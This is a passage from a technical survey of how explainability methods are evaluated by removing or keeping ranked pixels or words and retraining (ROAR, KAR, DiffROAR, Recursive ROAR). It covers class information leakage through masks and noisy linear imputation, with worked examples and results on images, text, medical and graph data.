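Hooker and colleagues gave KAR little weight because it is a "far weaker discriminator" of methods. In the workshop version, the largest gap between two methods was 7.08 points in KAR and 59.6 in ROAR. They inferred that choosing pixels to keep is easier than choosing pixels whose removal does the most damage. Redundancy makes this plausible, since keeping any one copy of the information preserves accuracy, but destroying the information requires finding every copy.

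This explains why KAR scores are close together but not why they are in the opposite order. A 7-point gap is also well above the variation between ImageNet runs, so KAR does distinguish some methods. On Birdsnap, keeping a random tenth gives 37.24%, and every method beats that by at least 10 points.

Mundhenk, Chen and Friedland (2019) argue in *Efficient Saliency Maps for Explainable AI* for using both ROAR and KAR. Suppose a map correctly identifies the least informative half of an image but scrambles the order within the other half. Once ROAR has removed the top half, the scrambling no longer affects the score, so the map can look very good at high levels of removal. KAR at 10% would reveal the error because it depends on which pixels come first.

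They therefore added up a method's KAR accuracies over the five levels and subtracted the sum of its ROAR accuracies. Using Hooker and colleagues' ImageNet scores, they obtained 0.04 for both the gradient and guided backpropagation, and 0.03 for Integrated Gradients. The same calculation gives 0.00 for random ranking, so on this measure the basic methods do barely better than chance rather than worse.

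With SmoothGrad-Squared, the combined scores rise to between 0.88 and 1.41. Nearly all of the increase comes from ROAR. The KAR sums of these six methods range only from 3.49 to 3.62, while their ROAR sums range from 2.12 to 3.58. Combining the tests therefore mostly reproduces the ROAR ranking and hides the disagreement between the two tests.

### The Birdsnap puzzle

The Birdsnap scores for SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients are the hardest to explain. A network trained on the top tenth of the pixels reaches 65.36% accuracy, the best KAR score of any method on that dataset, while one trained on the bottom tenth reaches 64.54%, the second-worst ROAR score. Both are close to the 66.65% for intact photographs and far above the 37% to 38% for a random tenth of the pixels.

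A good ranking should put the useful pixels at the top and leave little at the bottom. SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients does this on Birdsnap, with 55.32% accuracy from its top tenth of pixels and 12.40% from its bottom tenth. A ranking unrelated to the image should give about 38% for both. SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients fits neither pattern. The top and bottom of its ranking share no pixels, yet each is almost as useful as the whole photograph.

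Redundancy alone cannot explain this. It could explain why two separate tenths of an image each contain enough information to identify a bird, but a random tenth comes from the same redundant image, and a network trained on random tenths is right little more than half as often.

Guided backpropagation produces a second anomaly on the same dataset. Removing its top 50% of pixels gives 55.47% accuracy after retraining, while removing its top 90% gives 59.76%. The pixels left in the second case are a subset of those left in the first, so their values cannot hold more information about the species. Either the sparser images happen to be easier to learn from, or the network is using something other than the remaining pixel values.

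*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* suggested in 2019 that the positions of the missing pixels might explain ROAR's results, because they give a retrained model "additional cues". Later papers developed this idea into a theory of class information leakage. Others attributed ROAR's unexpected rankings to blurry attribution maps or to strongly negative scores at the bottom of the ranking.

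## Two extensions of 2021: comparing top with bottom features, and recomputing importance

Researchers soon applied ROAR to data other than photographs. *Zorro* (2021) used it to compare explanations of graph neural networks, and *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset* (Meng, Trinh and colleagues, 2022) used it on intensive-care records. Song and colleagues also list uses on text and time series.

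Two papers from 2021 changed the test. DiffROAR compares the top-ranked features with the bottom-ranked ones, and Recursive ROAR recomputes the ranking after each round of removal.

### The DiffROAR score

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) designed DiffROAR to test the assumption behind the plain gradient that pixels with larger gradients matter more to a prediction. They ranked pixels by gradient magnitude, ignoring sign.

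ROAR measures only one side of this comparison. If accuracy stays high after the top pixels are gone, the remaining pixels must be informative, but the missing ones may have been even more so. DiffROAR therefore trains two new networks of the same architecture. One learns from images that keep only the top $k$ per cent of pixels, and the other from images that keep only the bottom $k$ per cent. All other pixels become zero. The score is the difference in test accuracy:

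$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \mathrm{Acc}(\text{top } k) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{bottom } k)$$

If the top 20% of pixels give 60% accuracy and the bottom 20% give 45%, the score is +15 points. A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means the pixels with the largest gradients are less useful than those with the smallest.

On ImageNet, Hooker and colleagues' accuracies for the top and bottom tenths of the pixels give DiffROAR scores of +0.9 points for the gradient, +2.2 for Integrated Gradients and +52.2 for SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients. Mundhenk, Chen and Friedland's combined score is the sum of the DiffROAR scores at the five levels.

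The first two scores are close to that of a random ranking, although the pixels at both ends of those rankings were more useful than random pixels. The puzzling Birdsnap result is also hard to see from the score, since SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients would get only +0.8 there. DiffROAR is thus a good test of whether a ranking puts more useful features above less useful ones, but it obscures some of the strangest results in the 2019 paper.

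### Standard and adversarially trained networks

Shah and colleagues computed the score on four image datasets, for values of $k$ from 5% to 100%, and averaged it over five runs. They used ResNets on two of the datasets and simpler fully connected networks on the other two.

They also varied how they trained the network that the gradients explain. Adversarial training slightly alters each training image in the way that most increases the network's error, then trains the network to classify the altered image correctly. A budget, $\epsilon$, limits the size of the alterations.

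| Dataset | Network | Score after standard training | Score after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Fully connected | Positive | Positive and higher |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | Fully connected | Close to random at most levels | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Negative for $k$ below 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 (ten broad classes) | ResNet-18 | Negative for $k$ below 40% | Positive |

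Adversarial training raises the score on SVHN at $k=10\%$ by roughly 10 to 30 points. For one adversarially trained network, the top 5% of pixels gave about 40 points more accuracy than the bottom 5%. Larger perturbation budgets gave higher scores on all four datasets.

Shah and colleagues tested three other architectures at $k=20\%$. After standard training, DenseNet-121 scored about −5 points, Inception-v3 about +2 and VGG-11 about +1. After adversarial training, all three scored about +15. Gradients of ordinary image networks therefore do poorly across several architectures, but they are not always worse than random.

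The results did not depend on retraining settings such as the learning rate, or on whether zeros or random noise replaced the removed pixels. Without retraining, the ResNets still showed the same contrast between the two kinds of training, but the fully connected networks had positive scores after both.

The gradient is the same formula in every case, so its score depends on the network as well as the method. The low scores of standard networks may mean that the gradient misrepresents what these networks use, or that it correctly points to pixels that they use but that help a newly trained network less. DiffROAR cannot distinguish these explanations because it assumes that the retrained network learns the same features as the original. Shah and colleagues name this assumption as the main limitation of both ROAR and DiffROAR, and they constructed a dataset in which the relevant pixels are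 known.

### BlockMNIST

Each image in BlockMNIST consists of two square blocks, one above the other. The signal block contains a 0 or 1 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and this digit is the image's label. The null block contains the same figure for both classes, a square with two diagonals. Either block is equally likely to be on top.

Networks trained on these images reach 99.99% accuracy. Blanking out the null block leaves nearly every prediction unchanged, which is good evidence that the networks rely on the digit in the signal block. A faithful attribution map should therefore highlight only that block.

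The gradients of standard networks highlight both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlight only the digit. Shah and colleagues measured the share of top-ranked pixels that fell in the null block and found that it was much larger for the standard networks. This check involves no retraining, so it supports the DiffROAR results without relying on their main assumption.

Shah and colleagues propose that the gradient for one image also highlights places where the useful features occur in other images, which they call feature leakage. When the digit is at the bottom, the gradient still highlights the top block because many other images have their digit there.

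They tested the idea with a second dataset, BlockMNIST-Top, where the digit is always in the top block. On this dataset, the gradients of standard networks highlighted the digit and not the null block. These networks had learned to detect digits only at the top, since their accuracy fell from 100% to about 55% on images with the digit at the bottom.

The same pattern appeared with other pairs of digits, with all ten digits, and with Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time. All five methods highlighted the null block in standard networks trained on BlockMNIST, but not in networks trained on BlockMNIST-Top or in adversarially trained ones. Shah and colleagues also ruled out that the gradients were left over from the random starting weights, because gradients before and after training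 were uncorrelated and the later ones were at least ten times as large.

It is debatable whether the gradient is wrong here. Drawing a digit in the null block could change the prediction, so the network is sensitive to those pixels, and a gradient measures sensitivity. The mistake is to treat the gradient as a measure of what produced the prediction for this image. Shah and colleagues grant that the behaviour seems natural in hindsight, but point out that a user would take the highlighted null block as evidence that the network relied on it.

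### How much feature leakage explains

Shah and colleagues proved that leakage occurs in a simplified version of the dataset. An input has $d$ blocks of numbers and a label $y$ that is +1 or −1:

$$x = [\,\sigma g_1,\ \ldots,\ y u + \sigma g_j,\ \ldots,\ \sigma g_d\,]$$

The vector $u$ is a fixed pattern, the $g_i$ are random noise, and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. The block $j$ that carries the label is drawn at random from the first half of the blocks, so the second half never carries it.

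The theorem applies to a network with one hidden layer of unlimited width and to noise below $\sigma = 1/(10d)$. Under these conditions, some classifier with the widest possible margin between the two classes has a gradient of the same nonzero size on every block in the first half and zero on every block in the second. The gradient therefore shows which blocks can carry the label, but not which one does.

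The simplest case has ten blocks of one number each and no noise. One of the first five numbers is +1 or −1, and the other nine are zero. The first five numbers sum to the label, and the gradient of that sum is 1 in all five places. A trained network with 10,000 hidden units also weighted the five places equally, although it was flexible enough to single out the nonzero one for each input. The same network did so after adversarial training.

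Shah and colleagues present leakage as the key reason gradients do badly, but in this example it does not produce a negative DiffROAR score. Suppose $k$ is 10%, so one number remains, and ties are broken at random. The top-ranked number carries the label one time in five, which allows 60% accuracy, while the bottom-ranked number never carries it, which leaves 50%. The score is +10 points, and at $k=50\%$ it is +50. Leakage makes the ranking less precise but does not reverse it, so the negative scores of the ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 need further explanation.

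### The redundancy problem

DiffROAR also cannot distinguish between feature rankings when every feature carries the same information. Shah and colleagues give the example of a dataset whose features are all positive for one class and all negative for the other.

Partial redundancy is more common, and it can make a correct ranking look poor. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen et al., 2021) illustrates this with the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." Either "great" or "liked" is enough to show that the review is positive.

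Suppose a classifier relies only on "great". A faithful attribution method gives that word a high score and the other seven words zero. ROAR masks "great" and trains a new model, which can learn to use "liked" instead, so accuracy barely changes. Since "liked" has the same zero score as words such as "movie" and "it", ROAR may not mask it for several more rounds.

If ties are broken at random, it takes five removals on average to eliminate both words, compared with six for a completely random order. The faithful ranking thus appears hardly better than chance, although two removals would have been enough to erase the evidence.

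The decision stump that ignored a duplicate column had the same problem. Hooker and colleagues had suggested recomputing the scores to address it, and Madsen and colleagues made this part of the test.

### Recursive ROAR

Recursive ROAR works as follows:

1. Train a model on the full texts and score every word in every text.
2. Mask the highest-scored tenth of the words in each text, in both the training and the test data.
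3. Train a new model on the masked texts and record its performance on the masked test texts.
4. Use the new model to score the words that are still visible.
5. Mask another tenth of the words, chosen by the new scores. Words that are already masked stay masked.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until every word is masked.

A control masks the same proportion of words at random. In the film review, the second model relies on "liked", so a faithful method now ranks that word first and the next step removes it.

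From the second round on, the scores are computed on a retrained model, so the result measures how well a method works for an architecture and a dataset, not for one particular trained model.

Madsen and colleagues tested Recursive ROAR on Hooker and colleagues' artificial dataset. Its performance curve matched that of the ideal ranking, which removes the four informative features first, but plain ROAR's curve did not.

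A smaller example shows why recomputation helps even in a linear model. Let $z$ be the number whose sign is the label and $\eta$ an unrelated disturbance of the same typical size. The four features are

$$x_1 = 3z+\eta, \qquad x_2 = z+\eta, \qquad x_3 = \eta, \qquad x_4 = \eta$$

with a very small amount of independent noise in each. The best linear model is close to a multiple of $2x_1 - x_3 - x_4$, which equals $6z$. It gives $x_2$ almost no weight, even though $x_2$ contains information about the label.

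Ranking the features by the size of their weights puts $x_1$ first, then $x_3$ and $x_4$, and $x_2$ last. Plain ROAR removes them in that order. After $x_1$ is gone, a new model can subtract $x_3$ or $x_4$ from $x_2$ to recover $z$. Recursive ROAR re-ranks the remaining features by the weights of that new model, which is close to $x_2 - (x_3+x_4)/2$, and removes $x_2$ next.

| Features removed | Plain ROAR | Recursive ROAR | Ideal ranking |
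|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 100% | About 100% | About 100% |
| 1 | About 100% | About 100% | About 100% |
| 2 | About 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The original weights accurately described the original model, which did not use $x_2$. Plain ROAR penalises them because the retrained model does use it. Recomputing the weights after each retraining removes this penalty, since the new weights reflect the information the new model uses in place of what was removed.

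### RACU, a summary score

Recursive ROAR produces a curve for each combination of method, model and dataset. To make the curves comparable, Madsen and colleagues summarise each one as a relative area between curves, or RACU. Let $x_i$ be the proportion of words masked at step $i$, $b_i$ the performance with random masking and $p_i$ the performance with masking by the attribution method. At the last step, $I$, every word is masked. With $\Delta x_i = x_{i+1}-x_i$,

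$$\mathrm{RACU} = \frac{\sum_{i=0}^{I-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta x_i\big[(b_i-p_i)+(b_{i+1}-p_{i+1})\big]}{\sum_{i=0}^{I-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta x_i\big[(b_i-b_I)+(b_{i+1}-b_I)\big]}$$

The numerator is the area between the random curve and the method's curve. The denominator is the area between the random curve and a flat line at the performance with every word masked, which is the most any method could gain.

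Suppose random masking gives accuracies of 90%, 80% and 50% when none, half and all of the words are masked, and an attribution method gives 90%, 60% and 50%. The gaps between the curves are 0, 20 and 0 points, so the numerator is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.5)(0+20) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5)(20+0) = 10$$

The random curve lies 40, 30 and 0 points above the final accuracy, so the denominator is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.5)(40+30) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5)(30+0) = 25$$

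RACU is 10/25, or 40%. If the method had left 85% accuracy at the halfway point, its RACU would be −10%, meaning it would have done worse than random masking.

Even a perfect method scores below 100%, because the two curves start at the same point. In this example, which has only one masking level between none and all, the maximum is 60%. With masking steps of 10% and a random curve that falls in a straight line, the maximum is 90%. Two RACU scores are therefore strictly comparable only if they come from the same masking levels.

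An average over levels can also hide where a method fails. A method whose curve starts above the random curve and later drops below it could have a RACU of zero, the same as a random ranking.

### Results on text

In the 2022 revision of their paper, Madsen and colleagues tested four attribution methods on eight text datasets, with five random seeds for each combination. The tasks included judging film reviews, answering questions about short stories and detecting diagnoses in hospital notes.

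They used two kinds of model. A BiLSTM with attention processes a text word by word in both directions, then weights the words before making a prediction. RoBERTa is a much larger network, pretrained on a large body of general text and adapted to the task again in each round of retraining. The attribution methods were attention weights, the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and Integrated Gradients.

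The contrast between models is clearest on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. On the same test, Integrated Gradients has a RACU of −13.9% for the BiLSTM, which is worse than choosing words at random, and 56.7% for RoBERTa, which is more than half of the greatest possible gain.

Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task. This undercuts the long-running argument about whether attention weights are a faithful explanation, since they may be faithful for one task but not another. They had already reported in the 2021 version that methods considered unfaithful for images did well on text, and that Integrated Gradients was rarely worth its extra computation.

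A negative RACU is not conclusive evidence against a method, because the retrained model can use the positions of the masked words to predict the label.

### Medical data and graphs

Medical studies also produced rankings that differ from the ImageNet one. *Identification of critical brain regions for autism diagnosis from fMRI data* (Vidya, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods on brain scans of 884 people. The features were 1,000 correlations between the activity of pairs of brain regions, and removing a correlation meant setting it to zero. Integrated Gradients caused the steepest fall in accuracy. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of an input, did little better than random removal.

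Vidya and colleagues suggest that gradients suit connectivity data because its patterns are smooth and spread over the whole brain. They did not test this. They had also already reduced the data from 6,670 correlations to the 1,000 most useful for diagnosis, which may have helped because it probably left fewer interchangeable features than a photograph has.

Meng and colleagues predicted deaths in hospital from 43,005 intensive-care stays. Each patient has 164 measurements at each of 24 hourly steps, so an attribution method has to score 3,936 values per patient. *MIMIC-IF* (2021), the preprint of the same study, describes removing values in steps from 10% to 100% and replacing each with the average for that measurement. ArchDetect, a method originally designed to find interactions between features, did best for every model.

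They then used ArchDetect's scores to examine how much the models relied on patients' ethnicity and other demographic features. They had chosen this attribution method based on ROAR, so ROAR indirectly affected their conclusions about fairness.

Mayor-Torres, Medina-DeVilliers and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition*, found that the best method varied with the setting. Their networks used electrical recordings of the brain from 88 participants, with and without autism, to identify which emotion a person was looking at. They recommended SmoothGrad-Squared because it was the easiest to implement. They built each mask from a map averaged over a group of participants, so their results provide little evidence about explanations of individual recordings.

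On graphs, the test sometimes has little effect to measure. *GInX-Eval* (2023) removes the highest-ranked connections from a graph, then continues training the existing network on what remains. On four real-world datasets, performance fell by at most 30% and often stayed high after most connections were removed. The paper suggests that the network may depend more on the properties attached to the nodes and connections than on the graph's structure. If so, even a perfect ranking of the connections would produce a nearly flat performance curve.

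### The image results reconsidered

Hooker and colleagues' results come from a single architecture with standard training. The SNLI scores show that changing the architecture alone can move a method from below random to well above it, and DiffROAR shows that changing the training can do the same for gradients on images.

The failure is probably not limited to ResNet-50, though. The three other architectures that Shah and colleagues checked also did poorly, so poor gradients seem to be common in image networks with standard training.

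Part of the failure could also come from not recomputing importance, because a retrained ResNet-50 can switch to redundant pixels that the original network hardly used. The text experiments do not show how large this effect is on images, because they differ from the 2019 experiments in data and models as well as procedure.

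## Class labels that leak through the removal mask, and debiased removal in 2022

ROAR leaves visible holes in every image, and a retrained model can learn from their shape and position. Rong, Leemann and colleagues call this "class information leakage" in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022). They measured it and proposed filling the holes in a way that makes them hard to see.

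### Reading the label from the hole

Their example is a model that has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right side of an image. A good attribution method gives the object's pixels the highest scores, so ROAR deletes the object. Accuracy after retraining should then fall to 50%, but the deletion leaves a grey patch where the object was. The retrained model can use the patch's position to tell the side, so accuracy stays high and ROAR gives a correct explanation a poor score.

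The same leak makes a method look better in KAR, where higher accuracy gives a better score. Rong and colleagues imagine a useless map that starts masking at the top of the image for one class and at the bottom for the other. A retrained model can predict the class from the mask, so the map gets the best possible KAR score.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, had found a similar problem in explanation methods that train a network, called a selector, to pick out the important features. One such method, L2X, trains the selector together with a second network that receives only the selected features. On MNIST digits, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy with a single selected pixel per image. One pixel's brightness cannot identify a digit; the selector had classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in its choice of pixel. They warned that ROAR "can learn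 these encodings".

L2X's training objective rewards masks that encode the class label. Gradients and similar methods are not trained on such an objective, so it was an open question how much class information their masks contain.

### Leakage in text

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* describes the same problem for film reviews. If an attribution method identifies "bad" as strong evidence of a negative review, the test masks the word in negative reviews. The word stays visible in positive reviews that contain it ("not bad at all"), so its presence after masking signals a positive review.

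Masking a weak clue can make it stronger. Suppose there are 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, and "and" appears in 60 of the positive ones and 40 of the negative ones. A model that sees only whether "and" is present can reach 60% accuracy. If the test masks "and" only in the positive reviews, every review that still contains it is negative. The model can now label those 40 reviews as negative and the other 160 as positive, and get 140 of the 200 right, or 70%.

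The gain is possible because Madsen and colleagues compute each explanation for the correct label rather than the model's prediction. They do so because removing the evidence for a wrong prediction would help the model, and the result would then depend on the model's initial accuracy. However, using the correct label means the mask can contain information about the label that was never in the text.

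Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, proved that label leakage depends on which label the method explains. If the method has access to the true label, the features it selects can predict that label better than the full input does. If its scores depend only on the input, the selected features cannot do better than the full input on average. This includes scores for the predicted class, because the prediction depends only on the input.

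Hooker and colleagues used the predicted class, so their masks could not add information that the intact photographs lacked. Consistent with this, none of their retrained networks had a higher average accuracy than the networks trained on intact photographs. But a mask can still reveal information that was removed from a photograph, as in the left-or-right example.

In the text experiments, leakage showed up as performance that rose when more words were masked. RoBERTa's performance on bAbI-3, a set of artificial question-answering texts, increased slightly at 60% masking. Madsen and colleagues saw the effect mostly on artificial texts rather than real ones. Recursive ROAR limits it to some extent. If masking has made "and" a sign of a negative review, a faithful method should rank "and" as important in the next round, and the test will then mask it too.

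They also argue that leakage can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful. This is true when a method is compared with random masking, but when two attribution methods are compared, the one that leaks less gains an undeserved advantage.

### Splitting the outcome into three terms

Rong and colleagues used mutual information to separate what a retrained model can learn from the pixels and from the mask. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the image after filling. There are two ways to add up what the image and the mask together reveal about the class. One starts with the mask and adds what the image contributes, and the other starts with the image and adds what the mask contributes:

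$$I(C;M) + I(C;x' \mid M) = I(C;x') + I(C;M \mid x')$$

Rearranging gives

$$\underbrace{I(x';C)}_{\text{outcome}} = \underbrace{I(C;x' \mid M)}_{\text{feature information}} + \underbrace{I(C;M)}_{\text{mask information}} - \underbrace{I(C;M \mid x')}_{\text{mitigator}}$$

The outcome is the amount of information the filled image contains about the class, which limits how accurate the retrained model can be. With two equally common classes, the best possible accuracy lies between $(I+1)/2$ and $H_2^{-1}(1-I)$, where $I$ is the outcome in bits and $H_2^{-1}$ is the inverse of the entropy of a two-way choice. If $I$ is half a bit, the best possible accuracy is between 75% and 89%. Rong and colleagues use accuracy in place of mutual information because the two are closely linked and mutual information is very hard to compute for images.

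Feature information is what the remaining pixel values add about the class once the mask is known, and it is what the test is meant to measure. Mask information is what can be learned about the class from the mask alone.

The mitigator is the information about the class that the mask would add to the filled image. If the filled regions can't be detected, the image doesn't reveal the mask, so the mitigator is as large as the mask information and cancels it.

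If the filling is constant, anyone can recover the mask from the filled image by marking every pixel that has the filling colour, so $H(M \mid x') = 0$. The mitigator cannot be larger than $H(M \mid x')$, so it is also zero and does not offset any of the mask information.

These are the values, in bits, for the left-or-right example. In the last row, the test removes too few random pixels to hide the object:

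| Removal and filling | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigator | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object removed, constant filling | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Object removed, invisible filling | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Random pixels removed, constant filling | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With a constant filling, the correct explanation only ties with random removal. With an invisible filling, it gets the best possible score.

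The name "feature information" is slightly misleading, because the term covers only the information that the pixels add to what the mask already provides. Suppose a method removes a single corner pixel, at the top left if the object is on the left and at the top right otherwise. The feature information is zero because the mask already reveals the class. The outcome is one bit whether or not the filling is visible, which is correct because the object is still in the image.

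To reduce leakage, an experimenter can make the mask less informative about the class or make it harder to see in the image. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) takes the first approach. It uses images altered to trigger a backdoor, a hidden rule planted in the model, and replaces the highlighted pixels with those of the clean image. The paper argues that the mask then reveals almost nothing about the class. Rong and colleagues instead hide the mask. Ideally, the filled image would contain no information about the mask, but they note that this is generally impossible. If the image and the mask both depend on the class, they necessarily share some information.

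### A classifier that sees only masks

To measure how much real masks reveal about the class, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. It classified 84.5% of the intact test images correctly. They explained its predictions with eight methods: Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, each used alone and combined separately with SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad.

They then trained a second ResNet-18 on the masks alone, which are binary grids marking the pixels a method would remove. With masks from SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten classes.

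The leak also requires the mask to be visible in the filled image. To test this, a small network with three convolutional layers was trained to classify each pixel as original or filled in. Its error rate was almost zero when the filling was constant.

A mask can reveal the class in at least two ways. It may trace the outline of the object. It may also reflect the explained network's decision, since the attribution map depends on the predicted class. That network is right 84.5% of the time, so a mask that revealed its decision would be almost as useful as the image. The experiment doesn't separate these two possibilities.

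*Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) found leakage on small artificial datasets whose labels follow logical rules. Some inputs should have given a retrained model no information about the label. Masks from several methods, including Integrated Gradients, rarely added information to those inputs when the rules were simple, but consistently did so for two more complicated rules.

### How an informative method can do worse than random

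Random removal chooses pixels without regard to the image, so its masks contain no information about the class. An attribution method's masks usually contain some, which puts the method at a disadvantage in ROAR. It can score worse than random removal even if it removes more of the useful pixels.

For example, suppose there are two equally common classes and removed features are filled with a constant value. Random removal leaves 0.6 bits of feature information and no mask information, so the outcome is 0.6 bits. An attribution method leaves 0.2 bits of feature information, but its masks add 0.7 bits. The outcome is therefore 0.9 bits, and ROAR rates the method as worse than random.

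When removed features are replaced with a constant value, an attribution method beats random removal only if it destroys more additional information about the class than its masks reveal.

Leakage may also explain why the Sobel edge filter did worse than random removal in 2019. Removing an object's edges leaves holes that form a line drawing of the object, which a retrained network could still recognise.

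The same idea may explain the puzzling Birdsnap result, in which the top and bottom tenths of the pixels, as ranked by SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients, were each almost as useful as the whole photograph. A network could identify the species largely from the pattern of removed pixels, whichever tenth remained. When pixels are removed at random, the pattern contains no information about the species, so the network has to rely on the remaining pixels.

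Leakage could also explain why accuracy for guided backpropagation rose when the share of removed pixels increased from 50% to 90%, since the mask at 90% differs and may reveal more about the class.

This account of Birdsnap is an inference, because Rong and colleagues ran their mask-only test on CIFAR-10. Its classes are broad, such as dogs and ships, and a silhouette is less useful for identifying a bird's species than for recognizing a ship. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* reproduced the worse-than-random results in 2025 and offered a different explanation, attributing them mainly to pixels with strongly negative scores, which ROAR removes last.

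Integrated Gradients may also leak information through pixel brightness. Its formula multiplies by each pixel's distance from the baseline, which was black in the 2019 experiments, so brighter pixels tend to get larger scores, positive or negative, and the mask may partly reproduce the photograph. This cannot be the main cause of the Birdsnap result, because SmoothGrad on the plain gradient involves no such multiplication, and its accuracy with 90% of the pixels removed was slightly higher.

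### Noisy linear imputation

Imputation means filling in removed features with some value. Rong and colleagues wanted a filling that is hard to detect, fast enough to apply to every image in a dataset and free of settings that need tuning. Their solution, noisy linear imputation, uses the fact that neighbouring pixels are alike. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between a pixel and its direct neighbour is 0.89, and between diagonal neighbours it is 0.82. The filling works as follows:

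1. For each removed pixel, write an equation that sets it equal to a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each, so the weights add up to 1.
2. Insert the actual values of all neighbours that are still in the image. The removed pixels are the unknowns.
3. Solve the equations for the whole image together, as one linear system.
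4. Add a small amount of random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, to each solution.

Direct neighbours get twice the weight of diagonal neighbours because they are one step away on the pixel grid instead of two.

Suppose a single pixel is missing. Its direct neighbours have brightness values of 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, and its diagonal neighbours have 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. Each group adds up to 2.4, so the new value is

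$$\frac{2.4}{6} + \frac{2.4}{12} = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6$$

If the noise happens to be +0.05, the pixel becomes 0.65.

When two neighbouring pixels $a$ and $b$ are both missing, each appears in the other's equation. If the remaining neighbours contribute 0.52 to $a$ and 0.38 to $b$, the equations are

$$a = \frac{b}{6} + 0.52, \qquad b = \frac{a}{6} + 0.38$$

and the solution is $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.48$. A large hole produces many linked equations, but each involves at most nine pixels, so a computer can solve the system quickly.

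The noise is there to stop a network from learning the averaging rule and using it to identify filled pixels. Without the noise, a pixel that exactly equals the weighted average of its neighbours is almost certainly a filled one.

The small detection network made far more errors with this filling than with a constant one, but fewer than it would have with a perfectly hidden mask. The reported test removed pixels at random. Attribution methods can remove whole regions, where the filling becomes a smooth blur that may be easier to detect.

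Rong and colleagues also tried a generative adversarial network, which learns to fill in missing pixels realistically. Its masks were the hardest to detect, but it sometimes added false features, such as new patterns on a dog's body, and produced visible flaws when 90% of the pixels were missing. It also needed its own training and tuning, so they recommended the linear filling.

### What hiding the mask changes

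These are the accuracies of retrained networks on CIFAR-10 with half of the pixels left, for two of the eight methods:

| Pixels left | Constant filling | Noisy linear filling |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients, top half | 81.34% | 81.31% |
| SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients, bottom half | 74.95% | 67.52% |
| SmoothGrad on guided backpropagation, top half | 69.83% | 69.82% |
| SmoothGrad on guided backpropagation, bottom half | 73.37% | 70.47% |

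The new filling lowers accuracy for the bottom half (the ROAR result) by 7.4 points for the first method and 2.9 for the second, but leaves accuracy for the top half (the KAR result) unchanged. The holes reveal the same mask in both tests because the two halves are complementary. A likely reason for the difference is that the top pixels already contain most of the information the mask would reveal, so hiding the mask has little effect on accuracy.

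For SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients, the constant filling also produced an oddly flat ROAR curve. Accuracy was 74.94% with a tenth of the pixels removed and 74.95% with half removed. With the new filling, it fell from 69.72% to 67.52%.

Linear filling replaces the removed pixels with values computed from the remaining pixels plus noise, so it cannot destroy the information in the remaining pixels. The lower accuracy suggests that the networks had been using the mask, although the filled images may also be somewhat harder to learn from.

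Rong and colleagues overstate the result of the mask-only experiment when they conclude that pixel values "do not play an important role" in the evaluation. The experiment shows that a network could classify most images from the masks, but not that networks with access to the pixels ignore them. With the mask largely hidden, retrained networks still reached 67.52% accuracy on the less important half of the pixels. Traces of the mask may explain some of that accuracy, but probably not all of it.

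### Agreement between the two removal orders

Rong and colleagues describe ROAR as removing the most relevant pixels first and KAR as removing the least relevant first. An attribution method that ranks pixels well should do well on both tests. In the 2019 results on ImageNet, the two tests largely contradicted each other.

Leakage is a plausible cause. It raises accuracy in both tests, which worsens a method's result in ROAR and improves it in KAR. With a constant filling, SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients ranked worst of the four Integrated Gradients methods when removal started with the most relevant pixels and best when it started with the least relevant. With the noisy linear filling, it ranked best in both orders, and the other three methods also kept the same ranks.

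To measure agreement over all eight methods, Rong and colleagues ranked them at each level of removal and computed the rank correlation between the two orders. These are the results with retraining:

| Filling | CIFAR-10 | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| Noisy linear | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Generative network | 0.32 | 0.32 |

On CIFAR-10, the ROAR and KAR rankings were unrelated with the original filling but fairly similar with linear filling. Most of the change came from ROAR. Using linear filling in ROAR alone raised the correlation from −0.01 to 0.48, while using it in KAR alone raised it only to 0.16. This fits the accuracies above, where only the ROAR results changed.

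On Food 101, the improvement is about as large, but the final agreement is weak. Rong and colleagues note that the accuracy curves on this dataset often lie close together, so small differences can change the ranking.

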